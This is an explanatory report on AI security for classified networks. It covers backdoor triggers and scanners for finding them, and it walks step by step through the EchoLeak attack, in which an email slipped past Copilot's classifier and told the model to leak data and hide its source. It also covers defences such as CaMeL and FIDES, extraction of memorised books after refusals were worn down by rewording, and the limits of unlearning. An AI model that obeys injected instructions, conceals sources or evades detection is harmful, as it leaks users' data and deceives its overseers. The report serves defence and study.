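The bound holds only for prompts like those tested. If the trigger is a classification marking and none of three million test prompts contains one, the behaviour could never occur in testing and then occur with almost every document afterwards.

Testers who guess the right trigger need very few tests to expose the hidden behaviour. Even if the trigger works on only 8 per cent of tries, 36 tries give them a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. An agency should therefore build its tests from the markings, place names, dates, languages and file paths that its staff use. This takes little testing, but it can't cover arbitrary phrases, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion possible three-token triggers.

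### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The best-known evidence from a released model concerns an effect that may be unintended. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports the American security company's test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details to its standing instructions, such as that the code was for a bank or an organisation run by Uyghurs. They tried 121 versions of the instructions, including one with no added details, and ran every task five times with each version.

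The model produced vulnerable code in 19 per cent of its answers when the instructions had no added details, compared with 16 per cent for a Western open-source model, according to Lawfare. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 per cent. That is about eight more vulnerable answers in every hundred, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50 per cent. The model also refused 45 per cent of requests for code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after it had planned a full answer.

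CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. It suggests that political training led the model to associate their names with bad qualities, and that this association also affected the code it wrote. That would resemble the side effects that Betley and colleagues found when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. The link between the names and insecure code could also come from the original training text, if code that appears near these words on the web tends to be worse.

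Some of the effect may come from the measurement. Another model graded the answers, and it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91 per cent of the 85 cases a person checked. Sensitive words in the code itself might have influenced the grader. Each setting had only 250 answers, so even if the added details had no effect, the worst of 120 settings would probably come out about six points above a true rate of 19 per cent by chance.

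Chance is unlikely to explain everything, because CrowdStrike found significant effects for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, and a smaller version of R1 showed much the same pattern. The true increase could still be well below eight points, and its cause is unknown.

If sensitive words make a model write flawed code more often, the effect is harder to find than a trigger that makes a model write gibberish, because the model also writes flawed code without those words. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in flawed answers from 19 to 27 per cent, testers would need about 400 answers with the suspected words and 400 without them.

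### Tracing the data and signing the file

Developers can record where their training text came from, favour sources they trust and filter the rest. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* reports that in March 2026 the National Security Agency warned about poisoned data and treated training data and models as parts of the supply chain.

Ordinary filtering removes most of what an attacker might plant. Graf and colleagues used simulated posts to estimate how often text planted in website comment sections would reach the training data. Only 3.4 per cent of pages had comments. About 72 per cent of the planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those then passed the filters for language and quality. Together, these rates mean that text aimed at a random page has about a 0.13 per cent chance of ending up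 in the training data. To get 250 documents in, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is a lot of work for an individual but not for a state with automated accounts.

However, pages with ordinary comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2 per cent, so the filters were not recognising the attack. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first and the developer can inspect the data afterwards. An agency that receives only the finished weights can't inspect the training data.

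An agency can check that nobody has changed a model's weights in transit. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and the agency recomputes the fingerprint before loading the model. If someone has altered even a single number, the fingerprints will not match. This protects well against a swapped or altered file, as long as the key stays secret. It does not protect against poisoned training data, because the developer will have signed the poisoned model in good faith.

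Conventional malware scanners also miss planted behaviours. As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, they look for malicious code hidden in a model file that runs when someone loads the model. A planted behaviour is stored in the model's weights and contains no such code.

### Searching the model for triggers

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that searches for triggers without prior information about what they are or what they do.

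1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write whatever follows, 510 times with different settings. Poisoned models often reproduce the examples that poisoned them, including the trigger.
2. It collects strings that recur in this output.
3. It places each string before ordinary questions. A trigger tends to make the output unusually predictable and very different from the normal answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the question.
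4. It takes the ten most suspicious strings and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models trained to write a fixed sentence when they saw a trigger, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It often succeeded without the exact trigger, because part of a trigger can be enough to set off the behaviour. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20 per cent.

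These results are good, but the cases were fairly easy. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the behaviours were planted by fine-tuning. A model may memorise fine-tuning examples better than a few documents among billions. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. The scanner's first step relies on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. When Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the scanner on a model they had poisoned, they found only weak evidence of this memorisation (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

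Other scanners can also fail against attackers who know how they work. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) describes a way to find triggers by analysing a model's weights without running it. The method recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, on two small models, but in none of the 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it.

Another approach is to inspect a model's internal activity, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on everyday prompts, then look for prompts where the two still differ. For all eight poisoned models, prompts related to the trigger ranked well above chance. However, the researchers had deliberately included some of these prompts in the test set. An agency would need a clean model for comparison and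 test prompts close enough to the unknown trigger.

Triggers defined by meaning are especially hard to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a known bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy examples but failed with more realistic ones. Engineers who find a trigger may still not know how to remove it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features that detected a trigger almost perfectly did not always control the behaviour.

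An agency could also monitor the model's internal activity while it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites detectors that rated a triggered case as more suspicious than an ordinary one over 99 per cent of the time. It warns that the result may not carry over to other models or to attackers who train against the detector. Also, if only one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a detector that wrongly flags one ordinary prompt in 1,000 will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real one.

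Hu and colleagues recommend checking each of an agent's actions before it runs, whatever caused it. An agency could require a person to approve every deletion or transfer of files, which would block many harmful commands even if nobody found the trigger. A biased assessment involves no such action, so an analyst would have to catch it by comparing it with the documents.

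## EchoLeak: instructions hidden in a document the model reads

An attacker who cannot tamper with a model's training data can still control its answers through prompt injection, by hiding an instruction in a document the model will read. The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Labs, the research team of a security company, reported to Microsoft in January 2025. One email from a stranger could make Copilot send a company's internal data to an outside server without anyone clicking on anything.

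Copilot answers employees' questions about their work by searching their mailboxes, files, Teams chats and internal websites. At the time, it passed what it found to OpenAI's GPT-4. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can add text to a mailbox it searches by emailing an employee.

### How the data got out

The discoverers' own account is by Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The attack had five steps:

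1. The attacker emails an employee. Microsoft ran a classifier to stop prompt injections before they reached the model, but Aim Labs got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the employee, with no mention of AI.
2. The email waits until the employee asks Copilot a question. Retrieval favours passages close to the question in meaning, so an email on one subject would rarely come up. Aim Labs wrote a long email that covered many routine office subjects and repeated the instructions under each.
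3. The model receives the question, the email and the company's documents together. It follows the email, picks out the most sensitive information in its input and writes it into the web address of an image.
4. Copilot's software normally removes outside links and images from an answer, but it did not recognise one of the formats for writing them.
5. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, and its request for the image contains the stolen information. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites. One of these, a Teams service, would fetch any address it received, so it passed the request on to the attacker.

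The email also told its reader never to mention it, so Copilot did not cite it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. The attack could leak anything in the model's input, including the whole conversation and every document Copilot had fetched for it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in Copilot in May 2025 and published its notice on 11 June. It rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft found no sign of real attacks and that customers did not need to act. Microsoft could make the repair without their help because the flaw affected only a service that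 it hosts, as the company's entry in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* indicates. An agency running the same software on an isolated network would have had to wait for a corrected version, carry it in and install it.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on a widely used AI product. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The two descriptions are compatible, since some of the earlier attacks needed a click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one such attack on Copilot, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link that the user had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Another flaw, ShadowLeak, reported in June 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data left from the provider's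 servers, so the victim's own network monitoring could have missed it.

### Why the model cannot separate data from instructions

Databases once had a similar problem, which programmers solve by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database treats the text as data and never runs it as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. Software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens, and the model processes them all in the same way. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to disregard instructions inside documents. But this training, like training to refuse, only makes models tend to behave as intended, and it sometimes fails.

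The same sentence can be information or an instruction, depending on what the user asked for. "Send the revised figures to finance by Friday" is information if the user wants a summary of the email, and an instruction if the user has asked the assistant to deal with the inbox. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sorted users' requests by how far the assistant's action depended on the document. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, a standard injection succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases where the document specified the action, as when a user asks the assistant to do everything on a to-do list. The rate was between 43 and 64 per cent when the user named the action.

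Newer models resist these attacks much better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on each of five models without extra defences. The attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. But the attacks came from a fixed set, and the researchers warn that stronger ones might still work on GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 tasks that contained no attack, perhaps because the test environment looked like an attack. A model that refused this often on a classified network would renew the Pentagon's complaint about refusals.

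### What an air gap changes

Willison argues that this kind of theft requires access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. An air gap removes the last of these, so on SIPRNet the browser's request for the image would never reach the attacker.

An attacker's text can still get in with imported files, and an adversary can guess that analysts will give captured documents to a model. If an insider controls a web server on the network, an image address could also carry another user's documents to that server, so it makes sense to turn off automatic image loading even behind an air gap.

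The approved image sites that Ravia lists include two storage addresses whose names suggest they belong to Microsoft's clouds for Secret and Top Secret work. The commercial and classified versions may therefore share some code, and so could share this kind of flaw.

Some agencies give a model read-only access, so it cannot change files or send messages. F5's *IL5/6 won’t save you* (2025) argues that such a model is still vulnerable to prompt injection at Impact Levels 5 and 6. F5 sells products that filter prompts, but the argument is sound, because people still act on a read-only model's answers. Suppose a captured document contains a line that makes the model leave out every mention of a certain bridge. The analyst would get a well-written summary without the bridge and have no reason to look for it. Nobody has reported such an attack on a classified system, but one would be hard to notice.

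A read-only assistant can also show one user another user's files if it searches with its own account, which can open everything, instead of with the permissions of the person asking. Either an injected instruction or an ordinary question could then bring a restricted file into the answer.

### No reading up, no writing down

The classic rules for a computer that holds information at several levels of secrecy come from David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who wrote them for the US military. Bell (2005), in *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model*, dates the work to between 1972 and 1975. There are two main rules:

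- No reading up: a user cleared for Secret cannot open a Top Secret file.
- No writing down: a program that has a Secret file open cannot write to an Unclassified one, even if its user is entitled to open both.

The ban on writing down applies even to users with a clearance because the programs they run may be hostile. Such a program could copy a secret into a public file without the user's knowledge, and the rule prevents this whatever the program tries to do. A model that has just read an attacker's instructions poses a similar risk.

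Files also carry categories, which reflect the need to know. In an example from the University of North Carolina, a Top Secret label with the categories Nuclear and NATO outranks a Secret label with the category NATO. A person cleared for Top Secret with only the Nuclear category could not open the Secret NATO file, despite having the higher clearance.

Under these rules, Copilot could have read the stranger's email, because that is reading down. The rules would have stopped the leak by blocking the image request, which wrote internal data to a public place, but the email would still have influenced the answer. In 1977 Kenneth Biba proposed the reverse rules, which protect accuracy instead of secrecy by barring a trusted program from reading untrusted data. Applied strictly, they would stop an assistant from reading any outside email. *enclawed* (2026), a design for securing AI assistants,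 adopts Bell and LaPadula's rules and leaves Biba's for future work.

An agency can enforce the ban on reading up by checking permissions before retrieval, so that the search covers only documents the user may open. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) proposes this for cases such as a NATO system, where a user cleared only for Confidential must not receive a Secret document. The check has to come first because a model cannot reveal a document that never enters its input, unless it memorised the text in training. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that such controls often make a system less useful, slower or worse at finding documents. Permission checks would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was entitled to read both the email and the company's files.

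### One answer with two labels

Suppose an analyst called Baker asks a language model what is known about a foreign port. The system retrieves a shipping agent's email, which arrived with a batch of imported files, and a Secret report by a trusted colleague, and the model uses both to answer.

| | Secrecy | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Unclassified | Untrusted | Baker, Chen, Diaz |
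| Report | Secret | Trusted | Adams, Baker, Chen |
| Answer | Secret | Untrusted | Baker, Chen |

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the rule behind the last row. New text takes the stricter label of its sources on each scale, an operation they write as ⊔:

(Unclassified, untrusted) ⊔ (Secret, trusted) = (Secret, untrusted)

Only people on both lists of readers can see the result. This method, called information-flow tracking, lets software check each action by its labels without understanding the text. Baker can read the answer, but if she asks the assistant to send it to Diaz, the software blocks the message because Diaz isn't allowed to read the report. If the model tries to delete a folder after reading the email, the software blocks that too, because an untrusted source may have influenced the decision.

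The rule deliberately treats the answer as untrusted even if the model ignored the email, because it is hard to tell which source affected which word. Labels therefore tend to become stricter over time. Designers knew about this problem in 1969. Under one early scheme, looking up a word in an unclassified dictionary while writing a Secret report made the dictionary Secret. The method also depends on correct labels, and many of the Pentagon's labels are wrong.

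### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

If the model that decides what to do next reads the email, all its later decisions become untrusted, and the software has to block many useful actions. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by giving the deciding model only a name for the email, such as "email 1". That model can pass the name to a tool, or have a separate model without tools summarise the contents. If the decision depends on something in the email, such as whether it contains a meeting request, FIDES can limit the separate model to answering yes or no. An attacker who wrote the email can then influence only that answer.

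Google DeepMind's CaMeL is stricter. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), one model receives the user's request but no untrusted documents, and writes a short program for the whole job. A separate model without tools reads the documents. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks these records before every action.

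Suppose a user asks CaMeL to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to Julie. Hostile text in the notes can spoil the summary, but it cannot add a second recipient, because CaMeL has already written the program. If the user asks CaMeL to send the summary to whoever chaired the meeting, the name has to come from the notes, and an attacker could change it. The software can use the records to block the message if the named person is not allowed to read the summary.

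Peters-Gill and colleagues found a security gap when several CaMeL assistants work together. In their demonstration, an assistant copied text from a database of job applicants into a message to a second assistant, which treated the whole message as its user's request. A hostile line in the database made the second assistant email the applicants' details to an outsider. They closed the gap by making assistants send instructions and data separately.

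### What the defences stop and what they cost

Most tests of these defences use AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying bills and answering messages, into which researchers insert attacks. Filters, the simplest defence, try to recognise hostile text and remove it before the model reads it. Attackers have defeated many filters by adapting their wording.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Lost usefulness |
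|---|---|---|
| Filters (PIGuard and ProtectAI, tested by Ma and colleagues) | None for PIGuard and under 10% for ProtectAI, with fixed attack texts | Completed tasks fell by a quarter to a half |
| Permission checks before retrieval | No comparable figure; they limit what can leak | Slower or poorer search in many systems |
| FIDES with label checks (Costa and colleagues) | 0, down from 152 | Completion fell from 70–99% to 41–59%, depending on the type of task |
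| CaMeL on each assistant (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 0.2%, down from 12.9% | Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, in a separate test |
| No outbound connections | Leaks to outsiders stop; misleading answers do not | No live web search or outside services |

The studies used different models and tasks, so we cannot use their figures to rank the defences. FIDES's perfect score is also partly due to the labelling. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the test used it, whereas a real agency would have to guess where attacks might come from. The label checks stopped every attack even without FIDES's method of hiding text, but the assistant then completed only 20 per cent of the tasks in the messaging program Slack. It completed 48 per cent with FIDES and 93 per cent with no protection.

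Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces a model's usefulness vary widely. It was the most effective of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues compared, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of five models. In tests for *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The loss is smaller with better models, averaging 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the two strongest that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested. CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program without seeing the data, so the loss will probably keep shrinking as models improve.

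Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair because they ignore the work of the people whom many assistants without these defences ask to approve each risky action. They report that defences like FIDES and CaMeL reduce the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by up to 30 per cent. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, however, an ordinary assistant needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. An improved version of FIDES that knew the security rules in advance finished 59 per cent of tasks with no approvals, compared with 24 per cent for the ordinary assistant.

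This is a strong argument for label checks, because people who constantly have to approve requests stop reading them. The improved version can also ask the user to declare a whole email trustworthy, so an email listing ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten. That saves time, but a user who wrongly trusts a hostile email gives the attacker all ten approvals.

Neither FIDES nor CaMeL guarantees that an answer is right. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless, though they acknowledge that a hostile email could cause a summary to be empty. In an office, the worst damage usually comes from an assistant's actions, such as paying a false bill. An intelligence analyst mainly wants the answer, so these defences offer almost no protection in the bridge example.

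The labels can still help, because the software can warn Baker that her answer about the port draws on an untrusted email and then produce a second answer from the Secret report alone. If the two answers differ, she knows which email to read. Producing the second answer doubles the computing for such questions, and the method works less well when most sources are untrusted, as they would be for an analyst who studies captured documents.

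## Secret documents in the training data

Label checks work because the software has a record of which documents went into an answer. If an agency trains a model on a secret report, parts of the report may end up in the model's weights, and the model can repeat them to someone who isn't allowed to read it. A label check can't catch this, because the software didn't retrieve the report to produce the answer. The agency therefore has to decide before training whether the model may learn from classified files and, if so, who may use it.

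The Pentagon has been discussing training models on classified data since at least March 2026. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a plan to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on material like surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The training would take place in accredited data centres, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Company staff with clearances would see the data only in rare cases. Before using any classified data, the Pentagon wants to see how well models perform with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

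The plan as reported covers who may handle the data, but not who could use the finished model. According to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, warned that a model could reveal an agent's name, for example, to military users who lack the necessary clearance. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari* describes a leak to the internet as unlikely because the systems are offline, which leaves a leak between colleagues as the main danger.

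A model that learns from its users' prompts can also reveal unclassified material to colleagues who should not see it. DeLaCerda, in *Large Language Models*, an article on military legal practice, points out that prosecutors and defence lawyers in the same case belong to the same corps. If they shared a model that learned from their prompts, its answers to one side could reveal the other's strategy. *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Military Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it does not use data from GenAI.mil to train its public or commercial models. That statement does not clearly cover a model built only for the military.

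### Measuring memorisation

A model has memorised a text if it can reproduce the text from its weights. In the standard test, researchers give the model 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 38 words, and an exact match of that length is extremely unlikely unless the model has memorised the passage.

A single attempt misses passages that the model reproduces only sometimes. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated how likely the model was to produce the passage. They multiplied the probabilities that the model gave to each of the 50 correct tokens:

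p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If every token has a probability of 90 per cent, p is about 0.5 per cent. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1 per cent, or one success in 1,000 attempts. Even this threshold requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token. As a check, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on a novel published after the model was trained. p was below 10⁻¹³ per cent for every passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

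An agency could run this test on its own model, since it has the documents and can calculate p without generating any text. But the test is designed for long passages. An agent's name may be only three or four tokens long, and the model could reveal it in a sentence that appears in no document. Testers could look for such leaks by planting invented names in the training files and seeing how readily the trained model produces them.

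### Whole books from open and commercial models

Novels provide the best evidence of how much text a model can store, because researchers have the originals for comparison. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They tested a passage starting at every tenth character of each book.

Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages picked at random from the collection, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Passages it would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts covered 91 per cent of the Harry Potter book. The figure was 25 per cent for the older Llama 1 65B and 0.4 per cent for the much smaller Pythia 12B, although all three had trained on the collection. For *Sandman Slim*,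 a less famous novel, the figure was below 0.4 per cent for all three. The researchers got Llama 3.1 70B to write out nearly the whole Harry Potter book from just its first few words.

A security officer can't rely on an average memorisation rate, because a model that has memorised 0.6 per cent of its training text may have memorised the whole of a secret document.

Commercial models have safeguards against reciting books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once, while the other two complied only after the researchers had reworded the request many times. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter book, counting only nearly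 exact passages of at least 100 words.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Each row describes one run, with settings tuned separately for each model, so the researchers rule out using the figures to rank the models. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to continue after the first chapter. When Ahmed and colleagues started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more, so the weights contained more of the book than the first run had recovered. Harry Potter was also an unusually easy target, and most of their experiments with other books recovered 10 per cent or less.

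Researchers do not fully understand why a model memorises one text and not another, but larger models generally memorise more, and repeating a text in the training data generally makes memorisation more likely. Cooper and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. The only passages it could reproduce from one copyrighted book were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible, which had probably appeared in its training data from other sources.

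A model should be much less likely to memorise a secret report that appears once in its training data than Harry Potter, which appears many times. But text from important reports may also appear many times, because analysts quote them in summaries, briefings and later reports. Developers also often train on a small fine-tuning collection several times, which has much the same effect as duplicating it.

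Further training can make a model reproduce text that it seemed unable to recite. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models reproduced text from books by more than 30 other authors when given only plot summaries. Training on invented stories had little effect, so the researchers think that training on real books reactivates text the models stored during their original training.

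The headline figure, that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books, needs care because it combines 100 attempts at each passage and counts matches as short as five words. In the tests across authors, about three-quarters of the matched text was in runs of fewer than ten words. The long runs are more convincing. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o produced no run longer than 26 words from any of 81 books, but afterwards runs of 50 words or more covered 69 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

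Few people on a classified network would be able to fine-tune a model, so this attack is unlikely there. An accident is more plausible. Retraining a model for a new job, or to make it refuse less, could cause it to output secret text that did not appear in earlier tests, so an agency should repeat those tests after every retraining.

### Facts that become secret together

A model can also reveal a secret that none of its training documents contains. American rules allow officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts do not. Security specialists call this problem aggregation. The hypothetical list of military units most likely to have readiness problems is an example. The system in that example retrieved the records when it was asked the question, but if a model combines facts during training, no log will show which ones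 it used.

Most of the case for this risk is argument rather than experiment, but Ahmadi, Green and colleagues (2024) tried to demonstrate it in *Are LLMs Too Smart for Their Own Good?*, a paper from an American defence contractor. They took 15 internal documents about a piece of software and treated Unreal Engine, the tool used to build it, as the secret. Nine of the documents mentioned the tool. The researchers removed its name from four of them, which eliminated about 70 per cent of the references, then fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on questions and answers generated from all 15 documents. When they asked the model which software the developers had used, it answered correctly.

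This is weak evidence of aggregation, because five documents still named the tool and the model could have learned the name from them. It does show that partial redaction fails. To test aggregation, the researchers would have needed to remove every mention of the name and leave only indirect clues.

In 2024, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model can work out a fact that its training data never states. They fine-tuned models on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. A trained model could then say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models. Still, the experiment shows that a model can combine scattered facts during training, and today's models are far more capable. It is not known how often this would expose a real military secret.

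Correctly labelled files can together reveal something more sensitive than any of them does alone, so checking each file's label before training is not enough. The agency has to assess what the whole collection would reveal, as it would before giving all of it to one person.

### Who may use the trained model

The cautious rule is to classify a model at the level of its most secret training file and to limit its users to people who may read all the files. Information-flow tracking applies the same rule to an answer, and this extends it to the weights. If 60 people may read one programme's files, 50 may read another's, and 12 may read both, only those 12 would be permitted to use a model trained on both sets.

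The rule also makes everything the model writes secret until somebody reviews it, even a summary of a newspaper article. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that if a model keeps learning from new data, its classification may rise until the model is useless for its original purpose. The weight file becomes a secret document too, and anyone who steals it can search it for text for as long as they like.

Training a separate model for each programme, or compartment, avoids much of this. An alternative that needs fewer resources is to leave the main model unchanged and train a small set of add-on weights for each compartment, often less than 1 per cent of the model's size. The server loads an add-on only for users who may read the files behind it. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for five operators, each cleared for a different type of helicopter. Each operator gets a separate copy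 of the model with its own document index, and the system destroys the copy when the session ends. They note that separate copies do not help if the original model was already trained on everyone's files.

An add-on works only with the model it was trained with, so an agency with 50 compartments would have to train and test 50 new add-ons whenever it replaced the main model. Separate add-ons also stop the model from connecting one programme's reports with another's, and the agency may have wanted to train it to make those connections. Loading two add-ons together lets the model make them, but only for people cleared for both compartments.

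The simplest way to keep secrets out of the weights is to retrieve documents instead of training on them, as the government systems that Fortune (2026) describes do. If an administrator deletes a document from the store, the next answer will not draw on it. Retrieval does not prevent aggregation, as the readiness example shows.

Retrieval suits facts better than skills. A model may need thousands of examples to learn to recognise a vehicle in a radar image, which is too many to include in every prompt. The Pentagon's planned trial on unclassified images would be most useful if it compared a model trained on the images with one that was not trained on them but can look things up. If the difference in performance is small, there is little reason to train models on secret data.

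### Duplicates and differential privacy

Agencies that do train on secret files should first remove duplicates, which takes few resources and reduces memorisation. Exact copies are easy to find. A report that repeats two paragraphs of another with a few words changed is harder to find, although software can look for long runs of shared words. Removing duplicates does not prevent all memorisation, because a model can memorise a passage it has seen only once.

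Differential privacy does give a guarantee, in the form of a mathematical limit on how much any one document can affect the trained model. Let D be the training set and D′ the same set without one document. M is the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would give a certain agent's name when asked. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of training sets, in either order, and for every S:

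P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including the document can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times what it would otherwise be, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose that training without a certain report has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a model that names the agent, perhaps by a lucky guess. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so including the report can raise the chance to at most 2.72 in 10,000, plus δ. An ε of 8 gives little protection, because the limit rises to about 30 per cent.

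Differential privacy's guarantee applies to each document separately, so it weakens when a fact appears in several. If the agent's name appears in ten reports, the factors multiply, and at ε = 1 the limit rises to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the original chance, which is too high to provide any protection in this example. Differential privacy also does not prevent aggregation, because a conclusion that follows from many documents will still follow when any one of them is missing.

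The training software achieves the guarantee by calculating how each document would change the weights, limiting that change to a fixed maximum, and adding random noise to the total. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially on facts that appear in only one or two documents. Google used this method, with ε at no more than 2, to train VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model released in September 2025. Google found no memorised text in the 50-token test, but judged the model roughly as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

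An agency would probably lose less, because it could start from a capable commercial model and apply differential privacy only to the fine-tuning. But intelligence work often depends on a single report, from which a model trained this way cannot learn much. Differential privacy makes more sense for teaching a model things that thousands of documents share, such as military vocabulary or the format of a logistics form.

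### Removing a document afterwards

Many of the Pentagon's classification labels are wrong, so someone will probably eventually train a model on a file that should have been excluded. Deleting the file from the training set afterwards does not change the model's weights. Ahmadi and colleagues explain that one document may affect millions or even billions of weights, and that it is impractical to trace and undo those effects.

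The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the file. This is extremely expensive for a large model, so researchers have developed faster methods, known as unlearning, which adjust the trained model's weights until it no longer reproduces the text. It is difficult to prove that the text is gone. Testers can show that their own prompts don't extract it, but another prompt might, as happened when Ahmed and colleagues restarted GPT-4.1 at each chapter.

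Liu and colleagues' work on safety training gives another reason for doubt. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B readily reproduced books, but the version trained as an assistant hardly did. Fine-tuning the assistant on Murakami's novels recovered most of the memorised text, so the assistant training had suppressed it without removing it. Safety training isn't designed to erase anything, though, and a method designed for that might work better.

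However, direct tests of unlearning are not encouraging. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, and found that the models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. When the researchers compressed the models to four bits per weight, the figure rose to 83 per cent. Engineers routinely compress models this way to fit them on smaller machines, so an agency could undo the unlearning by accident.

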